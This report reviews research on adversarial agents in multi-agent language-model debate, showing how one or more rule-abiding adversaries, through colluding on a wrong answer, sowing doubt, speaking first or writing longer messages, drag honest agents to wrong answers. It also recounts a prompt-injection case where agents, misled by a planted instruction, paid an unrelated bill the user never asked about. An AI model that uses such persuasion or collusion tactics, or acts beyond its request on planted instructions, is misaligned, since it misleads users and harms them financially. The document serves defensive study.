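# Adversarial influence and the allocation of turns and tokens in multi-agent LLM debate

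## What is multi-agent debate, and what does it share out equally?

In multi-agent debate, several language models, called agents, answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own over one or more rounds, and combine the results into one answer. The agents may be different models or separate runs of the same one. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues proposed the version that much later work starts from. They hoped that agents would catch one another's mistakes.

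Most versions give every agent the same number of turns and the same per-turn cap. A turn is one opportunity to add a message that others will read, and the cap is the most tokens an agent may write in one turn. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that models read and write and by which their use is billed. Equal treatment is simple to program, and there is little reason to object to it when every agent is trying to get the answer right, but it also gives a full share of turns and tokens to any agent that is trying to get the answer wrong.

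### One question, three agents, two rounds

One of Du and colleagues' sample questions is how many gems are in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the right answer is 595.

Suppose agents A, B and C try this problem. In round 1 each works alone. A gets 595. B subtracts 35 a second time when counting the emeralds and gets 560. C makes an algebra mistake and gets 225. (The scenario is invented, but both wrong totals appear in Du and colleagues' transcript.) The program running the debate then copies each agent's full answer into the other two agents' prompts and asks all three for an updated response. In round 2, A stays at 595. B reads A's working, finds its own mistake and changes to 595. C follows B's round 1 working and changes to 560. A majority vote now gives 595, by two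 to one. A vote after round 1 would have had no winner, because all three answers differed.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning*, write the step between rounds as a formula. An agent's next input is the question, followed by its own last answer and then the last answers of all the other agents. With three agents, the other two read each message, except in the final round, when no agent reads the messages and they count only towards the vote. An adversary in a two-round debate therefore gets one message that can persuade other agents, and one vote.

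Reading other agents' answers uses tokens. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) calculates how many independent answers could be generated with the same number of tokens as a debate. For K agents and T rounds, the number is KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r is the share of the tokens used for a single answer that the model writes rather than reads in the prompt. If prompts are as long as answers (r = 0.5), a debate with three agents and two rounds uses as many tokens as nine independent answers.

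Du and colleagues tested debate on 100 grade-school maths problems, using a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. A single agent solved 77% of them, a vote among three agents solved 81%, and three agents debating for two rounds solved 85%. The error margins were about four points either way, so debate's gain over voting is uncertain on these problems. The gain was larger on arithmetic, where debate scored 82% and voting scored 69%.

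Later comparisons have mostly favoured voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found that multi-agent systems averaged about four points below baselines that drew repeated samples or had a matched budget. In one of the data sets, single runs averaged 67.0%, a vote among five agents 74.7%, and the same five agents after debating 71.5%. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, tested five open models on four reasoning tasks and found that voting without discussion matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, although the gap almost closed when the models had plenty of room. If discussion benefits honest agents this little, a small amount of adversarial harm is enough to cancel the benefit.

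How readily agents change their minds is less settled. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that agents with the same context switched options in only 4.1–5.2% of turns. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) found that at least one agent changed position in two thirds of debates between copies of Llama 3.1 8B on multi-step questions. These figures don't directly conflict, because the first is per turn and the second is per debate. Still, how often agents change their minds in one set-up is a poor predictor of how often they will in another.

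### What an equal share consists of

A debate protocol distributes at least six things: turns, length per turn, places in the speaking order, readers for each message, space in the context window, and weight in the final answer. The allocation rule determines who speaks, when, at what length and to whom, and the aggregation rule turns the final messages into one answer. Distributing one of the six equally does not make the others equal, and speaking order is the clearest example.

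*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies containing 151 debate designs. The agents write simultaneously in 47.0% of the designs, as in the gem example, and speak one after another in 42.4%. In the sequential format described in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the agent in position n sees the verdicts of the n − 1 agents before it in that round, and the first speaker in the first round sees nothing. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) gave one stronger and two weaker agents exactly four turns each and changed only the order. It tested ten pairings of seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. When the two sides started with different answers and the group adopted one of them, it adopted the stronger agent's answer 79.8% of the time if that agent spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke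 last.

Agents with equal turns can also have different numbers of readers. Even when every agent is connected to every other, as in 72.2% of the designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed, the first speaker's closing message in a sequential debate of three reaches two peers, while the last speaker's reaches none. Some designs deliberately limit who reads whom. *TodyComm* (2026) tests groups of six in which each agent may send or receive only one or two messages. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) describes a variant in which a summarizer model condenses each round and all the agents read the summary, so how much of a message gets through depends on the summarizer.

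A per-turn cap limits how much an agent may write, and agents use it unevenly. Hu and colleagues allowed each debate 960 generated tokens: 192 for each of two opening answers, 128 for each rebuttal, 64 for each closing statement and 192 for a moderator. The agents used about 85% of their allowance in rebuttals and about 15% in closing statements. The median debate on the multi-step questions used roughly half of the 960 tokens, so Hu and colleagues call the figure a ceiling rather than a budget. Two agents under the same cap may therefore present very different amounts of text to the others while both follow the rules.

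An agent's peers may also receive only part of what it writes. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents could write 350 tokens per turn on one set of maths problems, but their peers saw only the final answer, a stated confidence from 0 to 100 and a rationale cut to 140 tokens. The program listed these extracts in descending order of confidence, so agents had equal token limits but unequal prominence, which depended on the confidence they reported. An adversary could presumably claim 100 every time without using extra tokens.

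The context window is the most a model can hold at once, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Nguyen and colleagues treat it as a fund that reading and thinking both draw on. With a window of W tokens, a question of q, a fixed overhead of c, and n − 1 peer messages averaging m tokens, an agent has

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left to reason with. Take a window of 2,000, with 100 each for question and overhead, and three agents writing 300 tokens apiece. Each has 1,200 left. If one agent writes 900 instead, the other two drop to 600 while the long writer, who reads only their short messages, keeps its 1,200. The windows are still the same size.

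A majority vote, used in 46.4% of the surveyed designs, gives every agent equal weight in the final answer. A weighted vote (5.2%) deliberately gives agents unequal weight. In another 39.1%, a judge model decides the final answer, which may differ from the majority's. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which planted documents misled three of five agents into backing the wrong name, but the model combining the answers still returned the right one.

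### Public tokens and private compute

Turns and caps usually limit public tokens, the text that an agent shows to the others. Agents also draw on private compute, which includes hidden reasoning, discarded drafts, and training done before the debate. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Reasoning models*, explains that models such as GPT-5.5 think in reasoning tokens that the API does not display but that still occupy the context window and are billed. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts thinking tokens and total tokens as separate resources. An agent that drafts fifty versions of a 200-token message and submits the best has written 10,000 tokens but used only 200 public tokens.

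A cap can cover some of the private work. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had their adversary write a private block of reasoning and then a reply for its peers to see, and one cap covered both. But the experimenters had already chosen the wrong answer it would defend, usually by altering the correct one, and the cap didn't cover that preparation.

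An agent's public answer can differ from its private one. In the hiring-panel task of *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each agent gives one recommendation that nobody else will see and another to the panel, and it may share at most one of its private notes. Most debate protocols don't record a private answer, so whoever runs them sees only what the agents chose to publish.

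### Two-sided debate is a different game

"Debate" can also mean two debaters and a judge. In the best-known proposal, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human decides. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, contrasts Du and colleagues' converging agents with a 2023 design by Liang and colleagues. In that design, prompts tell two debaters to disagree, and a judge model picks a winner or calls another round. Motger and colleagues found no agreed definition that separates these designs from other kinds of debate.

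The difference matters a great deal for security. In a two-sided debate, the judge knows that one side is supposed to be wrong, and the debaters have no vote. In a cooperative debate among many agents, the same agents speak, read and vote, and each has some reason to assume that the others are trying to help. An adversary can therefore address the voters directly. Results about whether a judge can trust the winner of a two-sided debate do not carry over to this setting without further argument.

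### An adversary that keeps the rules

An adversarial agent, or adversary, is a participant that tries to make the group's answer wrong or to stop the group from reaching any answer. An honest agent tries to answer correctly, whether or not it succeeds. Liu and colleagues sort attacks by whether they target the orchestrator (the program that assigns tasks, routes messages and combines answers), the agents, or the documents and tools that the agents consult. This report focuses on the agents.

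One or more participants are compromised but follow the protocol's formal rules. They take their turns when due, stay within the length cap, send the usual kind of message and vote once each. They cannot edit anyone else's message or tamper with the count, but they can choose what to argue, use as much of the cap as they like, prepare in advance and, if there are several, coordinate. Nilayam and colleagues held their adversary to the honest agents' completion budget and output structure so that extra volume could not explain its influence.

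Keeping to the cap does not guarantee a usable contribution. When Nilayam and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker, it used its whole allowance without giving a readable final answer in 24% of its opening turns. This was a malfunction, but an attacker could do the same on purpose.

A compromised participant is easiest to imagine when the agents come from different suppliers. Du and colleagues tried a debate between ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 20 maths problems. Together they solved 17, while ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Bard alone solved 11. In Motger and colleagues' survey, 27.8% of the designs mix models. Nilayam and colleagues describe systems that take in answers from third-party models or tools as the realistic case for a compromised agent. The organiser of such a debate may see only a well-formed message that arrives on time, and not the other supplier's instructions, training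 or hidden reasoning. An intermediary could also interfere. Xu and colleagues reached all their models through a single service, OpenRouter, and anyone who controlled such a service could in principle alter any agent's words.

### Measuring the effect

Amplification is an adversary's effect on the result beyond the effect its vote would have had without discussion. If replacing an honest agent with an adversary lowers the number of correct answers per 100 by 5 in a plain vote and by 17 in a debate, the amplification is 12 points. Liu and colleagues' "amplification factor" is a different measure. It divides an attack's success against a debate by its success against a single agent, so a value below 1 means that the attack was less successful against the debate. A debate can score below 1 on that measure and still amplify in the sense used here, because the attack might have been even less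 successful against a plain vote.

The other two measures come from Nilayam and colleagues and track the honest agents. The flip rate covers only the questions that all honest agents first answered correctly, and is the share of these on which at least one honest agent ends up wrong. If this happens on 8 of 50 such questions, the flip rate is 16%. A flip does not necessarily mean that the group failed, since the other agents may outvote the one that flipped.

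The harmful-revision rate is the share of honest agents' answer changes that end in a wrong answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. In the gem example, B's change was corrective and C's was harmful, so the rate was 50%.

Both rates can be high with no adversary present, so figures for an attacked panel mean little without the same figures for an all-honest one. In Nilayam and colleagues' all-honest panel of three Llama-3.1-70B agents on hard maths problems, the flip rate was 13.6% and the harmful-revision rate was 89%. Making one agent adversarial more than doubled the flip rate but barely changed the harmful-revision rate, which was 87%.

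These measures make it possible to test the claim that equal shares may protect an adversary's access to a debate without limiting its effect. A rule that guarantees every agent a turn also guarantees the adversary one, but the adversary's effect has to be tested empirically. If equal turns and caps limit that effect, the adversary should do about as much damage in a debate as its one vote would do without discussion, and amplification should be near zero. If they do not, amplification should be clearly positive even though the adversary has stayed within every limit.

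## How much harm can an adversary do with only an equal share?

### One bad vote and no talk

An adversary can do harm without saying anything, because it holds a vote that would otherwise go to an honest agent. Suppose five agents answer a yes/no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right on 83.7% of questions. If one of the five always votes wrong, at least three of the other four must be right, which happens on only 65.2% of questions, a loss of 18.5 percentage points. Any rule that gives an adversary one vote in five allows this much harm. Amplification is any further harm that comes from discussion.

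*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does the same calculation for three agents that are each right 80% of the time. One permanent wrong vote lowers the panel's accuracy from 89.6% to 64.0%, because both honest agents have to be right. These figures assume two possible answers and independent errors. With many possible answers, honest agents' mistakes are spread across different answers and two correct votes can be enough to win, so one bad vote lowers accuracy less.

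Discussion changes the result by changing how often the honest agents are right. Say that reading the others' messages turns a share s of the correct honest answers wrong, and a share r of the wrong ones correct. An honest agent's accuracy then moves from 70% to 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3r. If s is 5% and r is zero, the five-agent panel with one adversary drops from 65.2% to 59.0%. If s is 20%, it drops to 40.7%. For the panel to stay level, r has to be 2.3 times s, because there are more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair. (The calculation still treats the agents as independent, which they no longer are once they have read each other.)

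### Early measurements with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Amayuelas and colleagues had three copies of a model debate for three rounds, then took a majority vote. They told one copy to defend a wrong answer and persuade the others of it. They used 100 questions from each of four sets, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, with five repeats. Final accuracy was 10 to almost 40 points lower than in debates where all the copies were honest.

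That range includes the lost vote. The round-by-round results separate the two effects, because the vote after round 1 includes the adversary's vote but comes before the agents read each other's answers. With GPT-3.5 on general knowledge, 55.6% of the votes were right after round 1 and 26.0% after round 3, so discussion alone lowered accuracy by 29.6 points. GPT-3.5 and three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B) all lost accuracy between the first and last rounds on all four sets, by 8.6 to 29.6 points. This loss equals amplification only if an all-honest debate would have left the vote unchanged, but nothing in the record of honest debate suggests a change that large.

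The pattern was different for GPT-4o, whose vote accuracy fell by about 6 points on general knowledge and on medicine but rose by 2.6 points on misconceptions and 8.8 on law. This is partly because GPT-4o didn't always play the adversary as instructed. On general knowledge, the adversary gave the correct answer a third of the time in round 1. On the legal questions, though, it was wrong 97% of the time by the last round, and the honest agents still improved.

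Amayuelas and colleagues extended the debate to nine rounds on the misconception questions, but agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger panels of up to six agents scored higher overall but lost a similar proportion of their accuracy over the rounds. Some models did better when warned that some agents might be trying to mislead them, but others did not.

### One adversary on an equal budget

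Nilayam and colleagues limited their adversary to the honest agents' budget. They ran panels of three agents for five rounds, with up to 4,096 tokens per agent per round. The agents worked independently in the first round. The main test used 262 of the harder problems from a competition mathematics set, and they ran everything three times.

Two of the three agents in every debate were honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B. The third was another honest Llama, an honest gpt-oss-120b (an open-weight model from OpenAI), or a gpt-oss-120b instructed to defend a wrong answer. The table's two middle columns cover only the first revision, and its accuracy figures are for the honest Llama agents.

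| Third agent | Answers changed | Changes that ended wrong | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 42.2% | 35.2% | 43.8% | 71.1% |
| Adversarial gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | 90.0% | 43.7% | 21.8% |

Nilayam and colleagues call the difference between the first and last rows of the harmful-revision column the adversarial penalty. The penalty is only 0.9 points, but it understates the harm. In the accuracy column, honest agents that started at 44% ended at 22%. The adversary's vote can't explain this drop, because a vote doesn't change another agent's answers.

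The penalty is small because the harmful-revision rate doesn't depend on how many answers changed. In 1,000 chances to revise, agents in the all-Llama panel changed 123 answers, and about 110 ended wrong. With the adversary, they changed 442, and about 398 ended wrong. The share is nearly the same in both panels, but the adversary's panel had 3.6 times as many harmful changes. The rate also had little room to rise, since it was already 89% without the adversary.

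The comparison with an all-Llama panel also leaves out how much an honest agent could have helped in the adversary's seat. An honest gpt-oss-120b raised the Llama agents' accuracy to 71%, and replacing it with an adversary lowered their accuracy by 49 points. Of those, 29 points were lost gain over the all-Llama panel, and 20 were a drop below it. Nilayam and colleagues make a similar point with the harmful-revision rate, which the swap worsens by 54.8 points, nearly all of it lost gain. Outright damage makes up a larger share of the difference in accuracy.

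The choice of measure affects the practical advice. Someone who adds an outside agent doesn't know whether it is honest, so Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely it would have to be hostile before adding it does more harm than good. For the Llama panel, that threshold is 98.4% when measured by the harmful-revision rate, which makes almost any unknown agent worth adding. The same formula applied to final accuracy gives about 59%. For a panel of 1-billion-parameter Llama models on grade-school maths, the same change of measure lowers the threshold from 76.5% to about 34%.

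A more capable panel lost much less accuracy. With gpt-4.1 in two of the three seats and the same competition problems, final accuracy was 74.8% with a third gpt-4.1, 81.4% with an honest gpt-oss-120b, and 74.5% with an adversarial gpt-oss-120b. Replacing the honest gpt-oss-120b with the adversarial one lowered accuracy by about 7 points, to almost the same level as three gpt-4.1 agents.

An adversary can change many answers while doing little net harm. When one gpt-4.1 agent attacked two others, the honest agents ended with exactly as many correct answers as in a panel with no adversary. But 78 answers were right only without the adversary, and another 78 were right only with it. Agents in the all-honest panel sometimes abandoned correct answers, and an adversary that never changed its position seems to have prevented some of this. More generally, agents change their minds for reasons other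 than their peers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) addresses this by comparing an agent that has read a peer's message with a solo agent given the same amount of compute.

Nilayam and colleagues also varied the quality of the attack on the gpt-4.1 panel, from a bare wrong answer with no reasoning to an elaborate false derivation, with 100 problems per version. The flip rates were 7.5%, 5.4%, 5.8% and 10.0%, in rising order of effort. That panel's flip rate was 8.7% with no adversary, so the attack barely worked, and the test can't show whether better arguments would make it more effective. They conclude that a committed wrong agent does the harm, whatever the quality of its argument. If they are right, a per-turn cap offers little protection, because a bare wrong answer takes only a few tokens.

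### An honest agent from another family

The adversary may already be on the panel. Nilayam and colleagues tested this case by making one of three Llama agents hostile and then replacing one of the two honest Llamas with an honest gpt-oss-120b. The adversary and the number of seats stayed the same.

Flips from a correct answer matter more when the panel includes an adversary than when every agent is honest. With two honest agents and one adversary, the panel wins an immediate vote on any question that both honest agents answer correctly, but it loses its correct majority if either of them flips during discussion. This happened on 30.8% of such questions in the all-Llama panel and 6.1% with gpt-oss-120b in one seat.

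Some of the improvement comes simply from replacing an honest Llama agent with gpt-oss-120b, which is much better at these problems. The flip rate covers both honest agents, so it falls when gpt-oss-120b keeps its own correct answers, even if it doesn't help the remaining Llama agent. The result shows that the panel became harder to mislead, but it doesn't show how much harder the remaining Llama agent became to mislead.

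With gpt-4.1, the effects were in the same direction but smaller. The flip rate fell from 9.1% to 5.4% on the competition problems. On a set of science problems, making one gpt-4.1 agent hostile raised the rate from 0.4% to 7.3%, and the honest outsider lowered it to 2.6%.

### Errors spread without an adversary

Honest agents can cause this kind of harm too. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had honest models of different strengths (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) debate each other. They tested ten combinations of three agents on three sets of questions and compared the majority vote before discussion with the vote after two rounds. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on common-sense questions. The worst result was a drop from 40.0% to 28.0% on general knowledge, for a panel of one Llama and two Mistrals.

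The design also allows an estimate of how much more harm an honest but weak agent does in a discussion than in a vote when it replaces a stronger one. Replacing one of three Llamas with a Mistral lowered the vote's accuracy by 5 to 10 points before discussion, depending on the question set, and by 8 to 14 points after it. Discussion added between 3.4 and 4.4 points to the loss on all three sets. When a Mistral replaced one of three GPT-4o-minis, discussion added between 0.8 and 2.8 points. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of one to four points, so none of these increases is reliable on its own, but the loss was larger after discussion in all six comparisons.

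Agents changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and an agent was most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the agents that they would score a point for each correct answer and should maximise their total. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

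A strong agent can also be wrong because of what it has read. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave false passages to honest agents in three-agent debates. On one set of questions, misinforming one agent lowered accuracy by 1 to 8 points, and misinforming all three lowered it by 13 to 26. One misled agent thus did about a third of the full damage or less, which is no more than its share as one of three agents.

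These results mean that an operator who sees an agent pull others towards a wrong answer can't tell from that alone whether the agent is hostile. They also mean that part of the damage in the attacked panels comes from a weakness that discussion has even without an adversary, which an adversary exploits by being wrong every time and never giving way.

### Three colluders out of five

Liu and colleagues report much milder effects. In their main experiments, five GPT-4o agents answered factual questions using document search, read one another's reports and revised once. A sixth model, the orchestrator, then read their answers, reasons and evidence and decided on the final answer. To measure an attack's effect, they counted the questions that the system got right without the attack but wrong with it.

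One adversary overturned 14.8% of the correct answers. Two that agreed on the same wrong answer overturned 17.0%, and three that did so overturned 28.3%. These percentages fit 8, 9 and 15 questions out of 53 or 54, so the difference between one adversary and two is a single question. Coordination among adversaries seems to matter more than their number, since three that each picked their own wrong answer overturned only 11.3%, and three that told different agents different things overturned 5.7%. Instructions that had nothing to do with the answer changed 1.9% to 3.8% of outcomes, which gives a rough idea of chance variation.

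Under a plain majority vote, three colluders naming the same wrong answer would have won every question, because they are a majority of the five agents. With the orchestrator deciding, they won only about a quarter, because it weighed evidence as well as counting votes. In one run, three adversaries ended up naming *Titanic* as the highest-grossing film, but the orchestrator still returned *Avatar*, on the grounds that the case for *Titanic* relied on fabricated sources.

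At most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with a correct answer switched to a wrong one. But an adversary can win without converting anyone, by making correct agents less sure, and a count of wrong answers can miss this. In another run on the film question, three colluders insisted on *Avengers: Endgame*. The two honest agents searched again, found nothing that settled the matter, and changed their answers from *Avatar* to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous". That left three firm reports against two doubtful ones, and the orchestrator sided with the majority.

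Using an orchestrator also has a drawback. With one adversary, only about 2% of the initially correct honest agents switched answers, yet the final answer changed on 14.8% of the questions. Most of those changes probably happened in the last step, when the orchestrator read the reports. A vote might have held up better, since four honest votes outnumber one, but this is an inference because Liu and colleagues did not take a vote on the same reports. They did test an attack on the orchestrator itself, which succeeded on every question.

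Liu and colleagues' amplification factor covers attacks that come from outside, through the task, documents or tools, but not the colluders. When they planted false documents in the databases of three of the five agents, the factor for wrong answers was 0.74, so the debate was harder to mislead than a single agent. But the single agent had the false documents, while two of the five debaters did not. In the case they describe in detail, no agent changed its answer during the discussion. The protection came from two clean sources and an orchestrator that preferred them.

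When the agents could take actions as well as give answers, discussion sometimes made the outcome worse. In one task, the user wanted only a change of address. A planted instruction led the agents to read an unrelated bill, and two of the five then recommended paying it. After one round of discussion, all five recommended it, and the orchestrator sent the money. A single agent that read the same bill changed the address and did not pay the bill.

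The cost measure divides the tokens used under attack by the tokens used without it. Three colluders brought the median down to 73%, so the debate used fewer tokens under attack. A compromised orchestrator that assigned pointless calculations raised it to 181%. The colluders were trying to change the answer, though, and an adversary that tries to stall agreement or use up the space available to the other agents could affect token use very differently.

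Newer models resisted better. With three colluders, the share of correct answers overturned fell from 28.3% with GPT-4o to 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. The same model filled every role, including the colluders, so some of the improvement could come from newer models playing the adversary's role less fully, as GPT-4o did in the earlier experiments. Even so, this evidence is the most reassuring, and it comes from the models closest to those people use now.

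### How harm grows with the number of adversaries

A single orchestrator that reads everyone's reports also fails once enough of those reports are adversarial. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, looked for that threshold by giving one agent the opinions of five peers and letting it decide after a single reading. Because there were no further rounds, this tests the last step of a debate more than the debate itself. The number of peers arguing for the same wrong option ranged from zero to five. Each peer gave a one-sentence reason, except in a separate experiment on message length.

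The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about race and ethnicity from a test of social bias. The questions come in two versions, one where the text doesn't contain the answer and the right choice is "unknown", and one where the text does contain it. The adversaries were GPT-4o throughout, and o4-mini is a reasoning model.

| Adversaries among five peers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
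|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer not in the text | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 88.2% | 47.4% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o, answer in the text | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 79.2% | 59.7% | 51.6% |
| o4-mini, answer not in the text | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 66.8% | 54.7% | 27.8% |
| o4-mini, answer in the text | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 71.7% |

One or two adversaries had little effect, but accuracy began to fall sharply at three, when they became the majority. Ko and colleagues found the same threshold for most of their models and tasks. Weaker models lost accuracy sooner. On the bias questions, Qwen2.5 7B lost some accuracy with the first adversary and more with each additional one. The ability to reason at length did not guarantee resistance. With three adversaries and a text that did not contain the answer, o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o.

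On harder questions the decline was more even. GPT-4o answered 46.8% of a set of science and mathematics questions correctly on its own, and 53.8% after hearing from five honest peers. Its score fell to 51.0% with one adversary among the five, 47.8% with two, 41.2% with three, and 19.5% with all five. For this model and these questions, consulting the group improved accuracy only while adversaries were a minority.

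A vote among the peers would have scored zero at that point, since three of the five were naming the same wrong option. An agent that reads the arguments still gets 67% to 88% of the bias questions right, so it resists much of the attack. When all five peers are hostile, nothing in their messages supports the right answer, and even o4-mini gets more than a quarter of the questions wrong among those for which it has the answer in front of it.

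### When debate amplifies and when it absorbs

Nilayam and colleagues provide the clearest contrast because they used the same problems, attacking model and token budget in both panels. The adversary left the Llama agents 20 points worse off than an honest third Llama would have, and the gpt-4.1 agents 0.3 points worse off. The equal budget does not explain this difference. The panels differed in how well the honest agents could work out the answer for themselves, and so in how often a confident wrong message could displace a correct one. Before any discussion, the Llama agents were right on 44% of the problems and the gpt-4.1 agents on 76%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o show the same contrast in the 2024 experiments.

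The effect of converting one agent depends on panel size. An adversary needs only one convert for a majority in a voting panel of three, but two in a panel of five whose honest agents all start out right. Amplification is therefore most likely in small panels of similar, weak models that decide by counting votes, which is also a cheap and common way to build a debate.

Absorption is most likely when both the honest agents and the aggregator can check claims against something other than what the agents say. Liu and colleagues met both conditions and also used stronger models than most earlier work. But they varied the model without varying the aggregation rule, so their results can't show how much each factor contributed. Nilayam and colleagues did not test a judge. Running a vote and a judge on the same attacked debates would isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, and it would take little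 extra work because the debates already exist.

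## Do length, speaking order and preparation buy influence?

Agents with the same number of turns can still differ in how much they write, when they speak and how well they prepare. A per-turn cap limits only how much they write.

### One long message among five

Ko and colleagues tested length with the same setup they used to test the number of adversaries, in which one agent reads five peers' opinions once and then decides. Four honest peers each gave a one-sentence reason, while one adversary defended a wrong option in one, three or five sentences, or in one or three paragraphs. The program shuffled the opinions so that order would not favour any peer, and the deciding agent had to answer without explanation. All six agents ran on the same model, either the 7-billion or 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

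The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on the bias questions about race and ethnicity. The word counts are averages for the 14B adversary on questions whose answers are in the text.

| Length of the adversary's reason | 1 sentence | 3 sentences | 5 sentences | 1 paragraph | 3 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words written by the 14B adversary | 58 | 79 | 118 | 112 | 253 |
| 14B, answer in the text | 91.4% | 89.1% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 81.2% |
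| 14B, answer not in the text | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| 7B, answer in the text | 85.8% | 86.4% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 82.7% |
| 7B, answer not in the text | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.2% | 92.2% | 90.4% |

When the text contained the answer, the 14B model lost 10.2 points between the shortest and longest messages on one set, and 9.5 points on a similar set about gender. When the text didn't contain the answer, message length made almost no difference to the 14B model. The 7B model lost 3 to 4 points on each of the four sets.

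The damage followed the number of words more closely than the number of sentences. The 14B adversary's single paragraph was about as long as its five sentences and did about as much harm. The first extra words did more harm per word than later ones. Going from 58 words to 118 added 4.9 points of damage, and the next 135 words added 5.3. Even the longest message was only about 340 tokens, roughly a twelfth of what Nilayam and colleagues allowed each agent per round. A cap tight enough to prevent the effect would limit agents to a sentence or two, too little for honest agents to show their working.

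The adversary had one turn in five but a much larger share of the text. If each honest peer's sentence was about 50 words long, an adversary writing 253 words wrote more than half of the peer text that the deciding agent read. An equal cap would have let the honest peers write as much, but Ko and colleagues did not test whether that would cancel the effect. They also did not pad the adversary's message with empty text, so a longer message always contained more argument as well as more words.

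With the 14B adversary, adding a second adversary lowered accuracy more than lengthening the first one's message. On questions with the answer in the text, replacing an honest peer with a second one-sentence adversary lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points. The two effects were closer for the 7B model, where a second adversary lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 6.5 points across the four sets and the longest message from a single adversary lowered it by 3 to 4.

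Oddly, length misled the larger model only when the text contained the answer. The "unknown" option may explain this. In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, the text describes a man who has just started getting counselling and a woman who is an experienced therapist, and the question is who provides counselling. Several honest peers said the woman. The adversary wrote five sentences arguing that the text does not give enough information to decide, and the 14B model agreed. A long argument that raises doubt pushes a model towards "unknown", which is wrong here but correct whenever the text lacks the answer. If this is the reason, much of the ten-point drop depends on the model having "unknown" as a legitimate option.

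Results on other tasks fit that explanation. On academic questions and questions about choosing software tools, the longest message lowered either model's score by less than 3 points. Some of these sets have only 200 or 300 questions, so one point is two or three answers.

*Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024) also found that the effect of length depends on the task. It tested discussions on summarisation, translation, paraphrasing and several kinds of question answering. Agents that wrote long responses could monopolise a discussion, particularly in summarisation. This makes sense when agents are building a shared text, because the longest draft offers the most material to keep, whereas a multiple-choice answer is a single letter however long the argument for it. An agent's position can also affect how much it writes. Agents with a central role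 and full access to the discussion wrote more on tasks that involved producing text, but not on multiple-choice questions or questions whose answers had to come from a passage.

Some evidence suggests that wordiness alone adds little influence. Xu and colleagues prompted some of their agents to be extraverted and others to be reserved. The extraverted agents generally wrote longer justifications but had almost the same influence as reserved agents in the same seat. When the stronger agent received the prompt, the share of disagreements it won fell by 3.0 points if it was extraverted and 4.1 if it was reserved. When the two weaker agents received it, their share fell by 3.9 points either way. However, all the agents had instructions to explain themselves very briefly, so their justifications probably differed much less in length than those in Ko and colleagues' experiment.

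One experiment could reconcile these results. It would start from a fixed adversarial argument, add either filler or further arguments, and let the honest agents write briefly or at length, on tasks with and without an "unknown" option. Until someone runs it, the best reading is that length gives an adversary a modest advantage, which is greatest when the other agents are brief and the task leaves room for doubt. (Long messages also use up space in the other agents' context windows, which is a separate problem from persuasion.)

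### The advantage of speaking first

An agent that speaks late in a sequential debate may abandon its answer before stating it. This would help explain why Xu and colleagues' stronger agent won more disagreements when it spoke first than when it spoke last.

One of their transcripts shows this. The question was what determines the standard dimensions of keys, the small metal parts that lock a wheel or gear to a shaft. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. But when it spoke after two copies of the weaker Flash-Lite, which had both chosen the thickness of the key, it chose thickness too. None of the three agents gave the right answer at any point in the debate. In another run, the experimenters told Flash to challenge the others and resist changing its answer without strong evidence. It stuck with the shaft's diameter, and both weaker agents switched to that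 answer in the next round.

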